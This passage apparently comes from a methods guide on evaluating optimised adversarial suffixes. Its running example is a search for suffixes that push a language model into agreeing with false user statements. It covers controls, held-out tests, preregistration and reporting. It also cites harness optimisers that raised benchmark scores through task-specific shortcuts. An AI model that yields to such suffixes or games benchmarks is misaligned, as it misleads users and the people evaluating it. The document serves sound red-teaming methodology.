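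The random suffixes have 20 tokens, with frequencies similar to those in the optimised suffixes, and go in the same position. Each optimisation run and each random search scores 2,000 candidates on the 100 search inputs, which requires 200,000 answers. Five optimisation runs and 19 random searches need 4.8 million answers, while all the held-out tests together need only 25,000. If that takes too much compute, the researcher can run fewer random searches. With five of each, the lowest possible p-value would still be 1/252.

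The researcher should write down the main outcome, the test and the decision rule before collecting any data, because the result can depend on choices that would otherwise stay open. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether an irrelevant number pulls a model's estimates towards it, using 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other defensible choices. The results ranged from an effect in the opposite direction to one stronger than people usually show. Researchers using Vaccaro's template record exact model versions, full prompts, the judge's instructions and the rules for excluding answers. They also record how many prompts and models they tried in pilot runs, because otherwise they could search freely and register only what worked, although a dishonest researcher could still misreport the pilot runs.

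*Visible but Not Avoided* (2026) registered further details, including the unit of analysis, the stopping rule, the budget and the result that would refute the hypothesis. In the suffix study, the unit is one complete search. The hypothesis is that directed search finds better suffixes than random search with the same budget. The researcher will reject it if the p-value is above 0.01 or the average advantage is below 5 points.

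Predictions made in advance often fail. Marchenko and Somov registered 18 predictions for their follow-up studies. Five held, nine failed and four held in part. Their main prediction about toxic comments would have counted as correct if they had recalculated the threshold after seeing the results.

### Results and how to divide them

| Condition | Search inputs | Held-out inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 10% | 10% |
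| Neutral text of the same length | 12% | 12% |
| Random suffix (average of 99) | 14% | 14% |
| Best of 2,000 random suffixes (average of 19 searches) | 31% | 22% |
| Optimised suffix (average of 5 runs) | 64% | 41% |

The optimised suffixes raise agreement on held-out inputs by 31 points. In table order, 2 points come from adding text, 2 from the randomness of the text, 8 from selection among random strings, and 19 from directed search. Agreement under the optimised suffixes is 43% when the user asks "Am I right?" and 39% when the user asks "Am I wrong?", so the suffixes do more than make the model say "yes".

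The first two parts are too small to interpret. Two points on 200 inputs is a difference of four answers, and the study used only one neutral text. By contrast, results for the 99 random suffixes have a standard deviation of 4 points, so their average is precise to about 0.4 points for these inputs. The highest result among them is 25%.

The 8 points for selection agree with the earlier formula for the best of K candidates. Random error on 200 inputs has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, which leaves about 3.2 points for real differences between random suffixes. The best of 2,000 should score about 30% on the search inputs and 21% on held-out ones, close to the observed 31% and 22%. A large discrepancy would have been a reason to check the code for mistakes.

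The 19 random searches range from 16% to 29% on held-out inputs, and the five optimisation runs from 33% to 47%. Every optimisation run therefore beats every random search. If directed search added nothing, any five of the 24 results would be equally likely to be the optimiser's. There are

24! / (5! × 19!) = 42,504

ways to choose five results from 24, and only one of them gives the optimiser the top five places. The exact one-sided p-value is therefore 1/42,504, or about 0.00002.

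This p-value doesn't measure the size of the advantage. Suppose the five runs scored 33%, 39%, 42%, 44% and 47%, and the random searches had a standard deviation of 3.6 points. A 95% t interval for the 19-point advantage runs from 12.5 to 25.5 points. The interval accounts for variation between searches but not for uncertainty from the choice of test inputs.

The division into four parts depends on the order of comparison. Suppose the researcher also searches through 2,000 neutral texts, and the best one scores 17% on held-out inputs. There are now two ways to get from average neutral text (12%) to the best random suffix (22%):

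| Order | Randomness adds | Selection adds |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness first | 2 points | 8 points |
| Selection first | 5 points | 5 points |

Neither order is more correct. Random strings vary more in their effects than neutral texts do, so selection gains 3 more points from them, and this extra gain comes from randomness and selection together. The share attributed to directed search also depends on the reference, at 19 points over a search through random strings and 24 over a search through neutral texts.

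Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divided real gains in a similar way. They studied programs that rewrite a model's harness to raise its score on a set of search tasks, and found significant gains in 21 settings. On average, giving the original harness as much computation as the rewritten one removed 14% of the gain, and disabling the benchmark-specific shortcuts they found in the rewritten harness removed another 54%. The remainder is an upper limit on general improvement, because they may have missed some shortcuts.

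The order matters here too, because Ding and colleagues measured the effect of computation on the original harness and the effect of shortcuts on the rewritten one. In one setting, the original harness with extra computation outscored the rewritten one, so computation accounted for more than the whole gain, and they capped its share at 100%.

### The same study with one fault at a time

The next table shows how a single fault in the study would change the division. The totals are in percentage points.

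| Version of the study | Added text | Randomness | Selection | Directed search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 2 | 2 | 8 | 19 | 31 |
| One random draw, first example | 2 | 13 | −9 | 25 | 31 |
| One random draw, second example | 2 | −4 | 21 | 12 | 31 |
| No held-out data | 2 | 2 | 17 | 33 | 54 |
| Unequal budgets | 2 | 2 | not measured | 27 | 31 |
| Lenient judge | 2 | 23 | 6 | 13 | 44 |

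**One random draw.** The researcher tests only one random suffix and runs only one random search. In the first example, the researcher happens to draw the suffix that scores 25% and the search that scores 16%. It would seem that random text explains much of the effect and that choosing the best of 2,000 suffixes lowers the score. In the second example, the suffix scores 8% and the search 29%, which suggests that random text makes the model more resistant to false statements. Directed search's advantage over random search is 25 points in the first example and 12 in the second. With only one random search, the p-value can't be lower than 1/6.

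Testing the same random draw in more conditions doesn't show how other draws would behave. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the random direction that lowered the target category by 6.6 points lowered it by 7.8 when the researchers doubled the steering strength.

**No held-out data.** If the researcher reports scores on the search inputs, the effect grows from 31 to 54 points and the advantage of directed search from 19 to 33. The researcher still correctly concludes that directed search works, but greatly overstates the effect. Luck probably doesn't explain all of the excess. If 2,000 suffixes all had a true rate of 41% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 58% on 100 inputs. The optimised suffixes average 64%, so they have probably also adapted to the particular statements used in the search.

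When the real effect is small, the same fault can hide a loss. *Bad Genius* (2026) tested a harness that an optimiser called Meta-Harness had chosen by its score on 30 search questions. On separate questions, it scored 9.8 points lower than the original, with an interval from −16.9 to −2.7. In Zhang and colleagues' random search experiments, the winner's own score correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in only 21 of 44 comparisons in mathematics and 15 of 44 in law. Those counts may be too low, because the researchers judged correctness against the average that SIREN estimates rather than the winner's true score.

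If the researcher skips the random searches and compares the optimised suffixes with the 99 random ones, the search budgets are unequal. The 8 points from selection are then attributed to directed search, which appears to add 27 points. A significance test will not reveal the mistake, because all five optimised suffixes do beat all 99 random ones.

Extra attempts can also favour the random suffixes. If the statements were all equally difficult, trying four random suffixes on each and counting a success if any of them worked would give a rate of 45%, compared with 41% for a single attempt with an optimised suffix. A reader might wrongly conclude that optimisation doesn't help. The published comparison of 392 attempts with one, which Chouldechova and colleagues criticised, had the same fault.

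**A lenient judge.** This judge counts a reply as agreement unless it opens with a correction. Random and optimised suffixes often make the model ramble, so the judge wrongly counts 30% of the non-agreeing replies as agreement, compared with 5% without a suffix or with neutral text. Measured agreement rises from 14% to 40% for the average random suffix and from 41% to 59% for the optimised ones. Random suffixes now seem to account for more than half of the effect, so a reader could wrongly conclude that gibberish alone makes the model agree with falsehoods.

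If the researcher used this judge only for the held-out test, they can rescore the stored answers with a better one. If the judge also guided the searches, the researcher has to repeat them, because they may have selected suffixes that cause rambling. For most of the models tested, *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a language model's verdicts alongside results from a judge that checks only how a reply begins, a method known to produce both false positives and false negatives. Reporting both lets readers see how much the choice of judge matters.

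### Faults that the controls miss

Held-out inputs can share a flaw with the search inputs. Ding and colleagues found such a flaw in LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result was possible, and this option was always the right answer. The same pattern occurred in the test questions. After optimisation, a small model correctly answered all 53 test questions that had such an option, but only 22 of the other 71. An ordinary held-out score would have hidden this difference. In the suffix study, the statements might all begin with "I'm fairly sure that", and the suffix might work only with those words. The researcher should therefore also test statements from another source.

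An error in the code can affect every condition. Xu and Chen describe an earlier search whose gain held up on new data. They later discovered that the program had been sending the model the correct answer as part of the conversation. Repeating the test could not reveal the error because it used the same program. When they introduced errors one at a time, repeating the test reproduced the resulting distortion in 9 of 20 cases. The researcher should print and read at least one complete input from each condition.

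### Which claim each result supports

A single verified answer supports only a narrow claim. The checklist in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) distinguishes an existence proof, which shows that one model behaved in a certain way at one time, from any claim that the behaviour will recur. Stronger claims require the patterns below. All comparisons use held-out inputs unless otherwise marked in the table.

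| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| One verified case, with no controls | This model can show the behaviour |
| The optimised suffix beats no suffix, but neutral text does equally well | Adding text changes the behaviour |
| The optimised suffix beats neutral text, but not the average random suffix | Unusual text changes the behaviour |
| The optimised suffix beats nearly all single random suffixes, but not the best of an equal random search | The content of the suffix matters, but finding it doesn't require directed search |
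| Several optimisation runs beat random searches with the same budget | This optimiser finds better suffixes than random search on this model and task |
| The optimised suffix scores well on search inputs, but no better than random suffixes on held-out ones | None about new inputs |
| The effect appears with only one judge | None about the behaviour until people have labelled answers from every condition |
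| The effect appears with only one form of question | The suffix triggers a particular answer in that form |
| The optimised suffix also beats random controls on a second model | The effect is not specific to the first model |

"Equally well" in this table means that an equivalence test succeeded.

### What a report must state

Existing checklists cover parts of such a study. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, researchers report the number of test items and runs, the exact model version, a comparison of any automatic grader with people or other graders, and the results that would refute their conclusions. The summary checklist has no item for how many candidate prompts they tried. Under GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural science reproduced in *The psychophysics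 of affect in large language models* (2026), researchers report what they used language models for, which here might include writing the false statements.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes an older checklist for evaluating defences against adversarial inputs, which comes closer to the random controls needed here. The paper recommends attacking each example with at least 10,000 random perturbations of the correct norm and checking that they succeed less often than optimised ones. It also warns against following the list mechanically, because a useless defence could probably pass every item.

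A missing record can limit what a study may claim, even when its experiments are sound. Xu and Chen treated all their fourth study's results as descriptive because they had not recorded one set of hashes (digital fingerprints of data) before the first replication run.

A report on an optimised prompt should state:

- the claim, and the result that would have refuted it;
- the exact model version, dates, settings and prompts (for a working attack, McCaslin and colleagues' advice to give sensitive details to an independent body, and publish its confirmation, would apply);
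- how the researcher chose, checked and divided the inputs;
- how the researcher generated each control, with its length, position and number of draws;
- the candidates, model calls and computation that each search used, including trial runs;
- search and held-out scores for every condition, with a separate result for each run;
- the judge's instructions and its error rates in each condition, with the number of broken outputs;
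- the statistical test, and the sources of variation that each interval covers;
- pilot studies, discarded runs and departures from the registered plan.
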